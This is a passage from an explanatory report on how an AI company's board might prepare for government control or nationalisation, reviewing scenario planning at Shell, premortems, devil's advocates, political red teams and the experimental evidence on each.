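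Neither version would reveal how likely the directors thought a takeover was. Companies write in prospectuses that something "could" happen, whether they think its chance is 1% or 50%. Anthropic wrote that AI "could" pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", while Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

Preparation is also hard to judge from public documents. Anthropic has challenged its blacklisting in court, and it sent senior technical staff to Washington the weekend after the export order, but a company could do both without having planned ahead. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz, but it presumably raised that money to pay for computing rather than to protect its independence.

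## Scenario planning: the method, Shell's record and the tests

Scenario planning means testing a company's plans against several different futures. The oil company Shell made it famous in the 1970s, when governments were taking oilfields away from foreign companies, so Shell's experience is directly relevant to nationalisation. In later tests, scenarios changed people's judgements and made them keep more options open. But people who imagine several futures in detail tend to overestimate how likely each one is.

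### How the method works

A scenario exercise starts with a decision. Suppose the board of the imaginary AI company is deciding whether to sign a ten-year contract for computing power. Participants list the driving forces that could make the contract good or bad, such as demand for AI, the price of chips, elections and relations with the military. Fairly predictable forces go into every scenario. Less predictable forces that matter enough are called critical uncertainties.

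In a common version of the method, participants choose two critical uncertainties and cross them to make four futures. For the AI company, they might choose how much control officials want and whether the company needs public money:

| | The company can pay its bills | The company needs public money |
|---|---|---|
| Officials want little control | Business much as before | A rescue with few conditions |
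| Officials want a lot of control | Government orders and lawsuits | A rescue in exchange for board seats or ownership |

Participants then write an account of how each future came about and check it for contradictions. For example, a government that is cutting its spending is unlikely to buy a $1 trillion company at full price.

Next, they test the decision in all four futures. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare scenarios to wind tunnels, because a company can use them to see whether its strategy holds up in rough conditions. The ten-year contract might do well in the top row but become a burden if a takeover drove customers away, so the board might prefer a shorter contract or pay for the right to cancel. Finally, participants choose signs that would show which future was developing, such as a draft law on taking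 over AI companies.

A forecast gives the probability of an event or the likely size of a number, while a scenario describes what the company would face if the event happened. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, argued that forecasts are dangerous because they are usually right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will be much like today, so their forecasts fail when a company needs them most. In the summer of 1981, for example, five prominent forecasters gave a median forecast of 2.1% growth for the US economy in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

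Many companies already prepare a best, a base and a worst case. These usually change only a few numbers, such as an oil price of $20 or $40 a barrel. An AI company's worst case might assume 30% less revenue but keep the same owners and directors. In a scenario where the government takes over the company, it could be the owner, regulator and largest customer at once.

Scenarios built by combining two uncertainties can be just as shallow. Wack, who ran Shell's scenario team from 1971 to 1981, had earlier tried this method at the company's French subsidiary. The team there combined a large or small supply of natural gas with a strict or liberal French policy on oil. The four resulting scenarios led only to "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions".

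Wack found it more useful to work out which parts of the future were already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river can predict that it will be high downstream several days later. An AI company's signed computing contracts are settled in a similar way, because the payments will come due whoever wins the next election.

### What Shell's planners expected before 1973

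From 1965 Shell planned with a system that looked six years ahead and assumed steady growth. Longer-range studies then suggested that the world would soon want more Middle Eastern oil than the producing countries would choose to sell. In 1971 Wack's team presented four scenarios, including one in which those countries tripled their tax on oil. Shell's top managers found nothing in them to act on. Wack blamed the scenarios, which listed the uncertainties without giving managers any way to judge them. The managers were used to uncertainty, since they regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling.

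The team then studied what each producing country wanted. Iran's reserves would soon start to fall, so the country would do better to raise prices than to pump more oil. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had good reason to leave oil in the ground. "If we were Iranian, we would behave the same way," Wack wrote. An AI company's planners could likewise ask what they would want from the company if they had the president's problems.

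In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. Three described a disruption of oil supplies around 1975 that private companies, governments or nobody might solve. The other three described ways the world might avoid a disruption, and the team wrote them partly to show managers how unlikely avoiding one would be.

One of these, the "three-miracles" scenario, required huge oil discoveries, producers who were happy to use up their reserves, and no wars or accidents. Shell's exploration staff thought there was a 30% chance of finding enough oil in any one region, but all the regions had to succeed. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the probability would be:

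0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

This reversed the usual burden of proof, because managers had to defend the assumptions behind business as usual. An AI company's board could do the same by listing what must go right for the company to stay independent for ten years. If there were three such conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding regardless of the others, the chance of all three holding would be only 51%.

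Top management liked the presentation and decided to extend scenario planning and to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. But Wack later found that no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on the scenarios, while the rest carried on as before despite having heard about the danger.

Wack's team tried again in 1973. It treated a disruption as certain, though it still didn't know when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise or how those involved would react. It told exploration managers that they were "about to lose the major part" of their concessions, the rights to extract oil in a country, and told refiners to expect slow growth. It also considered what would happen if the shock came five or fifteen years late, to see how much Shell would regret preparing too early. A board could use the same check to estimate the cost of a false alarm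 about nationalisation.

The embargo came in October 1973, about two years earlier than the team had expected, and oil prices quadrupled. Wack admits that some managers became convinced only then. Shell may therefore have changed its behaviour partly in response to the crisis itself.

### What Shell gained and what it lost

According to Shell (2013), its 1973 scenarios helped it make billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. This is the company's own estimate, and nobody can know what Shell would have done without the scenarios. After the oil shock, any oil company had good reason to stop building refineries.

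The scenarios didn't save Shell's concessions. Venezuela, for example, nationalised its oil industry at the start of 1976, including Shell's business there. Shell had also lost assets this way before the scenarios. Mexico took over its operations in 1938, and in June 1972 Iraq nationalised a consortium in which Shell held almost a quarter. By the time Wack's team warned of more takeovers in 1973, a manager could have expected them just from reading the news.

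Shell did adapt to its losses. The historian Jenny Andersson's *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) describes how Shell's planners interviewed managers from 1974 to help them stop regretting what they had lost and consider exploring outside OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. Exploring elsewhere, like Anglo-Iranian's investments outside Iran, could limit the damage from a takeover but not prevent one. An AI company would find this strategy harder to copy, because a government that took over the parent company would get its operations in every country.

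Historians also doubt that scenarios changed Shell as much as the usual story suggests. *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022) reports the historian Bretton Fosbrook's view that the story owes more to business-school teaching than to events at Shell. Wack and others promoted the method heavily afterwards, and in 1988 Wack helped found a consultancy that sold scenario exercises. Turnbull agrees with much of this criticism but found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios did influence Shell.

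Other oil companies also foresaw supply problems. Andersson reports that a BP study in 1967 predicted that OPEC would restrict supplies. Turnbull notes that several companies warned governments about shortages. Wack's team may have been better at persuading managers than at predicting events. Turnbull describes the team's odd plan, made at a French monastery, to frustrate senior executives for four or five days until they became receptive.

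Shell also used its scenarios to influence governments. Its planners urged oil-importing countries to save energy, which would weaken the producers' bargaining position and, they hoped, discourage nationalisation. But the embargo brought oil companies very large profits, and Britain's Labour Party considered nationalising the industry there too. In the 1980s Shell's planners wrote that "huge profits become political vulnerabilities". That warning also applies to AI companies facing Senator Sanders's plan.

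### Tests on students and experts

Unlike Shell's history, experiments can compare people who use scenarios with people who don't. Early results conflicted. In 1993 Schoemaker reported experiments in which MBA students estimated quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after working with scenarios, so they had become less sure of their estimates. This would be useful for finance chiefs, whose ranges are far too narrow. However, the experiments had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges because they thought about the question twice.

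In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) gave 186 participants one scenario, two scenarios or, as a control, none, and then asked them to predict how something would change over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than the control group. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not make people less confident than reading one, even though a main reason for writing several is to prevent overconfidence.

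The two results conflict less than they seem to. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguished people's confidence from the width of the ranges they gave, which varied with the number and type of scenarios. A director might therefore accept a wider range of outcomes for the company and still feel surer of their own judgement. The tasks also differed. The MBA students chose familiar business questions, while Kuhn and Sniezek's participants were psychology students who predicted things like the murder rate in Chicago.

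Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, which is the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same facts are described as a gain or a loss. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked through an elaborate method may well think it helped.

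The most realistic evidence comes from workshops for American transport planners. For *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues asked experts which roads, railways and ports deserved investment over the next 30 years. Many were company owners, transport executives or government planners. Each expert gave recommendations before the workshop, studied one scenario in a small group, and then compared results with the groups that had studied the other scenarios.

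At a state transport department, the experts changed their recommendation or their confidence in 55% of cases. At an ocean port, they did so in 69%. Their average confidence barely changed, because some people became more confident and others less. At the port, it was 81% both before and after.

Studying a single scenario pushed port experts' opinions towards investments that suited it. Among those who changed their minds, 63% became more favourable to investments that their group had found useful in the scenario, and 69% became less favourable to investments that the group had found wasteful. A board that read only a nationalisation scenario might similarly approve precautions that made sense only in that future.

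The experts who had been most certain changed their judgements least often. At the port, they changed 37% of them, compared with 71% for the whole group. If some AI executives are as sure as Alex Karp claims they are that nationalisation "can't happen", one workshop may have little effect on them.

In a third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in 13 types of infrastructure. They chose the least flexible option, committing to specific projects, 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while a more flexible option rose from 12% to 23%. This is probably the most encouraging result for a board, because a flexible plan can help in a government takeover even if the board misjudged how likely one was. For example, an AI company might pay extra for a computing contract that it could cancel.

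None of the workshops had a control group, so some of these changes may have been random. People often give slightly different answers when asked the same question twice. The experts also weren't accountable for the investments. They might have been less willing to choose flexibility if the extra cost had come out of their own budgets.

*Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a business game in which players had to live with the results of their choices and could succeed only by abandoning a strategy that had stopped working. Players who analysed several scenarios were more likely to switch, because they came to believe in a new strategy. The effect depended on how well they had been doing before. AI companies were growing fast in 2026, so their boards had no obvious failure to respond to by changing strategy.

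It is harder to show that scenario planning makes companies perform better. Phadnis and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis, in which companies that used scenario planning grew faster and earned higher profits. But successful companies may have more time and money for such exercises. The method's popularity isn't good evidence either, because hardly anyone had tested scenarios by 1981, when 38% of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using them.

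Growth and profit may also be the wrong measures of whether scenario planning helps companies prepare for nationalisation. If a precaution pays off only in a takeover that has a 2% chance of happening, 98% of the companies that buy it will do slightly worse on those measures than companies that don't.

### Why detailed stories seem likely

Imagining an event can make it seem more probable, even without new information. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Carroll reported in 1978 that people thought the result they had imagined was more likely.

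Details can have a similar effect. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The average estimates, published in 1983, were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

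These answers can't both be right, because every future that contains the invasion and the suspension also contains the suspension. For any two events A and B:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy. The story was easier to believe because the invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension.

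Scenario writers add reasons and details on purpose. A story about nationalisation might include a cyberattack, a public panic, an emergency law, a failed lawsuit and a purchase of the company's shares. If each step had a 70% chance given the steps before it, the whole story would have about a 17% chance (0.7^5). Readers who found every step plausible could easily put it above 50%. Nationalisation could also happen in other ways, so its total probability would be higher than this story's.

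The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts make such mistakes too. In experiments he published in 2005 (summarised in Econlib, 2006), political experts considered possible futures for Canada, including several in which Quebec left and the country broke up. Before the exercise, their probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total was 158%, although only one future could happen.

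The exercise also made the experts less accurate, because they raised their estimates for events that did not occur. Open-minded specialists on the subject made the largest errors. Experts attached to one big theory did better, since they dismissed the stranger scenarios. On an AI company's board, a former defence official who could imagine many routes to a takeover might therefore be especially likely to overestimate the risk.

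Schoemaker suggested that such errors could be useful, because a vivid story might counteract a manager's overconfidence. A director who had never considered nationalisation might need such a story to take it seriously. But there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. The same story could raise one director's estimate of the probability of nationalisation from 0.2% to 2%, and another's from 2% to 20%.

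### Turning scenarios back into probabilities

A board can correct some of this inflation with arithmetic. It first defines outcomes that cannot overlap and that cover every possibility, and then makes their probabilities add up to 100%. If p₁ to pₙ are the estimates after the scenario exercise, the corrected estimate for outcome i is:

pᵢ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

Suppose the imaginary AI company's directors estimate the strongest form of government control that the company will face within five years. Their answers add up to 160%, so they divide each by 1.6. They then compare the results with base rates and published forecasts, and adjust them again:

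| Strongest form of control | After the scenarios | Scaled to 100% | After checking base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government orders at most | 80% | 50% | 68% |
| Minority stake | 40% | 25% | 23% |
| Operational control without ownership | 24% | 15% | 6% |
| Nationalisation | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| Total | 160% | 100% | 100% |

With a loss of $400 billion, scaling reduces the expected loss from nationalisation from $64 billion to $40 billion, and base rates reduce it to $12 billion. The base rates therefore matter more than the scaling in this invented example. Scaling assumes that the directors exaggerated every outcome by the same proportion, but they probably exaggerated the most vivid ones more. Base rates involve judgement too, since the directors have to decide which past takeovers are comparable. The directors should write down their estimates before the exercise, so they can see how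 much the stories changed those estimates.

A large forecasting tournament supports combining the two approaches. In its first year, from September 2011 to April 2012, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to a 45-minute scenario course, a 45-minute probability course or no training (*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, 2014). The scenario course taught people to imagine more possible futures and make sure the probabilities added up to 100%. The probability course taught them to use base rates, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy.

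The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a forecast and what happened. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. On questions that stayed open for at least a month, forecasters who worked alone had these average scores:

| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
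|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the groups, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with none, and people with probability training were more accurate still, though the differences were modest. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) later reported that less than an hour of training to counter common biases improved accuracy by 6% to 11% in a four-year series of tournaments.

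The tournament may be a poor guide to forecasts of nationalisation over five or ten years, because its questions stayed open for about three months on average. It also tested only accuracy, and a scenario exercise could be worthwhile without improving anyone's forecasts if it led a company to hire lawyers or negotiate a more flexible contract.

According to Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020), Tetlock and the forecasting researcher J. Peter Scoblic suggest using short-range forecasts as signposts that show which long-range scenario is developing. An AI company's board could forecast whether Congress will hold a hearing on public ownership in the next six months, or whether the government will take a stake in a competitor this year. The board would soon learn whether these forecasts were right, whereas it might wait decades to learn whether 3% was a sensible estimate for nationalisation.

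## Premortems, devil's advocates and red teams: how they work and what tests found

A board can ask people to attack a plan instead of testing it against several futures. In a premortem, a group imagines that the plan has failed and explains why. A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred plan, and a red team attacks the plan or plays an opponent. Experiments suggest that premortems make people less sure of a plan and that devil's advocates can improve decisions. The evidence on red teams is mostly anecdotal, and in the best-known case the sponsor overrode the result.

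### How a premortem works

Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, described how a premortem usually works. The team hears a briefing on the plan, and the leader then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of, including reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of being impolitic. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. The project manager later reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

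Suppose the imaginary AI company's board is about to approve its ten-year computing contract. The chair asks the directors to imagine that five years have passed and the contract has ruined the company, and to write down why. One director might write that demand for AI fell, and another that the government rescued the company in exchange for half the seats on the board. The exercise is meant to counter overconfidence. It is also meant to help directors who stay silent because they think nobody shares their doubts, since writing down a reason for an imaginary failure is easier than telling the chief executive that the plan is a mistake.

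Klein describes a session on software for military planners in which a team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. In another of his examples, an executive at a large company blamed the imaginary failure of a billion-dollar environmental project on a government agency that had changed its policies. People in a premortem can therefore raise political causes without being asked to. But Klein devised the method and chose the examples, so they don't show how often a session finds nothing useful.

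The chair also has to decide how much of the failure to describe. If the chair says only that the contract failed, the directors may not think of the government, just as the mechanics overlooked the missing branches of the fault tree. If the chair says that the government took over the company, the directors have to explain how it happened, but the board won't find out whether anyone would have thought of it unprompted. The board could run the open version first, then the specific one. Neither version shows how likely a takeover is, because the chair made up the outcome.

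Koller and Lovallo, who write about business decisions, advise that neither the chief executive nor the project's main supporter should run the session. The same reasoning applies to the last step of Klein's method, when the project manager gets the list. On a board, an outside director could decide which objections need an answer.

### The claim of a 30% gain

Klein wrote that imagining that an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and credited this to a 1989 paper by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. But Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 paper measured how many reasons people gave. Those who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who imagined that it might happen. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were.

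*Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a paper about helping patients to stop smoking, repeats the mistake by describing the 30% as a gain in accuracy.

In an invented example, a board lists ten reasons why a plan might fail, and four of them are useful. After a premortem it lists 13, but still only four are useful. The number of reasons has risen by 30%, while the useful share has fallen from 40% to 31%. If one of the three extra reasons had instead identified a problem that would have ruined the company, the premortem would have been far more valuable, but the number of reasons would still have risen by 30%.

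Mitchell and colleagues also found that treating the event as certain affected people's explanations more than placing it in the past rather than the future. When people treated it as certain, they gave longer explanations and relied more on specific episodes. A chair should therefore say that the plan "has failed" rather than that it "might fail", and needn't worry much about the imaginary date. But specific episodes also make a story easier to believe, so a premortem could inflate directors' estimates of the probability of a takeover, just as a detailed scenario could.

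### What later premortem experiments found

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and compared five ways of evaluating it. According to Collins, the premortem reduced students' confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then suggested solutions, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

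*Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports a similar fall in confidence in an experiment with 53 students, who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had succeeded did not differ reliably from a control group. A second experiment, with 43 students, found no difference between doing a premortem alone and doing it in a group. The sample was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the result suggests that directors could save meeting time by writing their lists beforehand.

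Lowering people's confidence improves their judgement only if they were overconfident. Suppose a plan has a 70% chance of success. A premortem that lowers the directors' estimate from 90% to 75% makes it more accurate, but a fall from 70% to 55%, also 15 points, makes it less accurate.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) tested the quality of the risks people named, which is more relevant to a board. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which method had produced them. The premortem teams named more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding the problems that had surprised the planners of the real project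 behind the exercise. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2018), reports that the premortem beat brainstorming in three of its hypothesis tests.

This is probably the best evidence that a premortem can uncover a tail scenario. But 101 people in teams of that size make only 17 to 25 teams, or about ten for each method, and they all worked on the same case. Engineers also know a lot about fuses, and a board of technology executives might be much worse at imagining how a Senate committee could take over their company.

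Another experiment came closer to measuring results. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets completed six timed field exercises, half of them with a premortem and half with a standard military review of the plan. With the premortem, the teams committed fewer fouls, were less likely to fixate on one approach, and took no longer to plan or carry out the task. The cadets found out within a single exercise whether their plan worked, but a board planning for a government takeover might wait ten years to find out.

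### Blaming the weather

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports the largest set of premortem experiments, and the results are less encouraging. In four studies, 2,345 people predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Some imagined a bad result and listed reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or were not asked to imagine a result.

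People who did a premortem became less confident, particularly compared with those who had imagined success. But they blamed their imagined failure more on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, than on their own skill or effort. They were no more likely to do anything to improve their results, such as doing research or revising a prediction, even though most participants were playing for money.

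With nationalisation, this bias might make directors more likely to mention the government, which is an outside cause, but it might also encourage them to write "a hostile president" and stop there. Anglo-Iranian's directors could have blamed Iranian nationalism in the same way, without mentioning their refusal to open the company's books. A chair could ask every director to add one thing the company did to bring about the takeover. Colleagues might also challenge such an excuse in a real meeting, whereas the participants in these studies worked alone online.

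A company could ask an AI model to write the list. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict which factual questions their own forecasts will disagree on. The test covered 15 real-world questions, such as whether Frontier Airlines' parent company would file for bankruptcy, and 59 college basketball games. The questions the models predicted matched the real points of disagreement less often than a random shuffle would have. For the basketball games, the models had read all the reports the forecasts relied on, so missing information can't explain that result.

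Reber and colleagues used several kinds of prompt, including a premortem, so their study doesn't isolate the effect of premortems. They also measured what forecasts disagreed about, not what caused the events, and most of the models were small. Generating many forecasts and comparing them in pairs worked better. Directors could do something similar by each writing down a probability of a takeover, with reasons, and then spending the meeting on the facts they disagree about.

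### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

A devil's advocate looks for flaws in the group's preferred plan, and the group then revises the plan or defends it. This is meant to stop people from agreeing too early. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, a second team builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. If an AI company's plan assumed that officials would always prefer a contract to ownership, a devil's advocate would challenge that assumption. In dialectical inquiry, the second team would write a strategy for the company in case officials wanted ownership.

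Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry with consensus, in which group members discuss a case until they agree. Groups that used either of the first two methods made better recommendations and identified better assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and accepted their groups' decisions more readily.

*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found similar results among middle managers who were rising quickly in their careers. Dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy both led to better decisions than consensus, and neither did better than the other. Groups also made better decisions in less time as they gained experience, so a board that tries a devil's advocate only once may not see the method's full benefit.

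In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), groups with a devil's advocate produced significantly better recommendations than their members did individually, on average. Consensus groups did not, so their members seem to have gained little from meeting.

Results in the wider literature are more mixed. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* described earlier results on both methods as conflicting. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk concluded that a devil's advocate led to better decisions than accepting an expert's recommendation, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less consistent. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised past research as favourable to both. Schwenk's comparison with expert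 advice is relevant to boards because directors do something similar when they read a paper from management and approve its recommendation.

Lower acceptance could be a serious drawback. If officials gave an AI company until Friday evening to accept their terms, the board would need its directors to stand behind its decision. But a director who accepts a decision less readily may have understood its weaknesses.

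Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Real dissent led groups to produce more original ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, including one in which the group knew the advocate believed the assigned position. In a related experiment, people who heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

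A likely reason is that the group does not have to take an assigned objection seriously. It knows the advocate will stop when the exercise ends, so it can reply politely and move on. A real dissenter might vote against the plan, resign or turn out to be right. If a director of an AI company already believes that nationalisation is likely, the chair would do better to ask that director to speak than to assign someone else to argue the case.

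If no director really disagrees, a devil's advocate is better than no criticism. Nemeth and colleagues measured how many ideas people had and how original they were, which doesn't show that the dissenters were right. A director who had been certain since 2020 that the government was about to seize the company would be a real dissenter, but might not improve anyone's forecast.

### What a political red team needs

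AI companies already employ red teams, but these usually test models, for example by trying to make one help with a cyberattack and reporting what worked. A political red team attacks the company's assumptions about other people. It might play the Defense Secretary, a senator or a competitor and try to take control of the company by any legal means.

Anthropic's export order in June 2026 involved both kinds of problem. A team testing the model could have found the problem that Amazon's researchers reported. A political team would have asked what might happen if a shareholder took such a finding to the White House. A company could have hundreds of people testing its models and nobody considering political risks of this kind.

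A political red team needs to be independent, because people rarely attack a plan as hard as they could if its owner decides their pay. It also needs access to the real contracts, the legal advice and the company's past dealings with officials, or managers can dismiss its findings as uninformed. These requirements conflict, because outsiders are more independent but managers are less willing to show them confidential material. One solution is a mixed team, with a former official to play the government and a company lawyer who knows the documents.

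The red team should be free to choose its own moves, and someone should be required to respond to its findings. Its report should go to the board or a committee of outside directors, because the executive who wrote the plan could soften the report if it went to them first. At Anthropic, for example, the team could report to a director elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than to one of the founders.

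Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a pre-mortem*, describe an outside red team that Miller led for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007. The team reviewed about two dozen military concepts and strategies, and they report that it and its sponsors learned something new from every premortem. They warn that internal opponents can use the results to kill a good plan, that a leak can distort public debate, and that participants can weaken a plan in a futile effort to remove every risk. They therefore held their premortems quietly, with people they trusted, and kept no written record.

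An AI company's board shouldn't copy that last precaution completely, because a gap in the minutes can hurt directors in a Delaware lawsuit. The board could at least record in the minutes that the exercise took place and what decisions followed.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Miller learned about premortems from Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general who had led the opposing side in Millennium Challenge, the most famous red-team exercise. The US military's Joint Forces Command held this war game in the summer of 2002. It cost about $250 million and combined computer simulations with live exercises involving thousands of troops. The American side, Blue, was testing new ideas about fast, high-technology warfare. Van Riper's side, Red, represented the forces of an imaginary country in the Persian Gulf.

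Blue expected to listen in on Red's communications, so Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier. When Blue demanded surrender, Red struck first with a mass of missiles and small boats. The attack sank 16 American ships in the simulation, including an aircraft carrier, and would have killed thousands of sailors in a real war.

The organisers restored the ships, then told Red to expose its air defences so that Blue could destroy them. They also stopped Red from attacking some of the arriving troops. Van Riper gave up command of Red before the exercise ended. Blue won, and officials said that the exercise had supported their new ideas. Joint Forces Command later acknowledged in its report that the limits on Red had become so tight that they scripted the ending.

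Restarting the game was defensible because thousands of troops were waiting to train, and ending the exercise after a simulated defeat in the first few days would have wasted most of the money. Presenting the later victory as evidence that the ideas worked is much harder to defend, since Red could no longer use the tactics that had defeated them.

Van Riper was independent, because he had already retired, and he knew enough about Blue's plans to exploit them. But he had no control over the rules, and his sponsor had a stake in the result, since the command promoting the ideas also ran and judged the exercise. A board could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose a red team playing the government takes control of the company within an hour by threatening its export licences. The chief executive calls this unrealistic and restarts the exercise without export controls, and the company survives.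 The directors should see both results. They should also agree beforehand who may change the rules and what will count as losing control.

People are more likely to write about a scandal or a success than about an ordinary exercise, so we can't infer from one famous failure how often sponsors override red teams, or from Miller and Rosenblum's good experiences that red teams usually help. No published trial seems to have compared companies that used political red teams with similar companies that did not.

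### What the experiments measured

Researchers have measured these methods' success in several ways, but a method can do well on each measure without making anyone better at foreseeing a government takeover.

| Measure | Example | What a good result could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | Mitchell and colleagues on imagining an event as certain | The extra reasons are trivial or wrong |
| Confidence in the plan | Keysor and colleagues on premortems | The plan was sound and people now trust it too little |
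| Rated quality of risks or decisions | Schweiger and colleagues on devil's advocates | Assessors liked a decision that would fail in practice |
| Number of original ideas | Nemeth and colleagues on real dissent | The ideas are original but useless |
| Performance on a task | The Army cadets' field exercises | The method works only when feedback is quick |

Organisations that use these methods often judge them by the number of risks they identify. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, recommended premortems after almost eight years of use, in which teams had identified up to 60 risks in about half a day. This is efficient, but a board that meets a few times a year can't discuss 60 risks, and the number doesn't show whether the projects went better.

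None of these experiments tested whether people made more accurate forecasts of rare political events, and such a test would be very hard to run. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and a premortem raises directors' estimates from 0.5% to exactly 2%. For a yes-or-no event, the simplest version of the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is half the score used in the forecasting tournament. On this version, the average improvement from replacing an estimate q with the true probability p is:

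(p − q)² = (0.02 − 0.005)² = 0.000225

The scores vary from event to event by far more than the average improvement, because most of the events don't happen. A researcher would need about 1,400 independent events for the average improvement to reach twice its standard error, the usual threshold for distinguishing an effect from luck. The improvement is still large for the board, because it quadruples the board's estimate of the expected loss.

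Researchers could get better evidence by tracking what boards do after these exercises. They could randomly assign companies to a premortem, a red team or an ordinary discussion, and check a year later whether each company had hired lawyers, changed a contract or named somebody to deal with a government demand. This would measure preparation, which matters even if forecasts don't improve.

### When the exercise becomes a ritual

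A board can hold one of these exercises, then approve the same plan and feel better about doing so. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *The Premortem* (2017) quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's guess that a premortem on a plan "about to be adopted" generally won't lead people to abandon it, but will probably improve it. Koller and Lovallo go further, saying that premortems come after the decision to proceed and are not designed to change it.

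This is sensible for a new fuse, where the team only needs to know what to fix. But a board considering a ten-year computing contract may need to decide whether to sign at all. If it holds the premortem after the chief executive has announced the deal, the directors can add a clause or ask for a legal memo, but they can hardly reject the deal.

The recovery in confidence that Veinott and colleagues found could make this worse. Suppose directors are 85% sure of the contract at first, 60% sure after imagining its failure, and 80% sure after suggesting solutions. If the memo is the only solution anyone carries out, the risk has barely changed, but the directors believe they have dealt with it. Delaware judges also look at whether directors followed a process, which gives a company a reason to hold the exercise even if nobody intends to act on it.

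No experiment has shown that premortems make boards approve bad plans, but Klein seems to worry about misuse. According to Capital Allocators' *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, he co-wrote a paper, *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, about how Wall Street misuses the method.

A board can guard against treating the exercise as a formality by holding it before the vote and writing down in advance which findings would make it change or reject the plan. It can also count how often the exercise changes a plan. If an exercise done seriously should change about one plan in five, the chance that ten in a row change nothing is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. For 20 in a row the chance is about 1%, and the directors would have reason to suspect that they aren't taking the exercise seriously.

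## AI simulations and a worked exercise for a board

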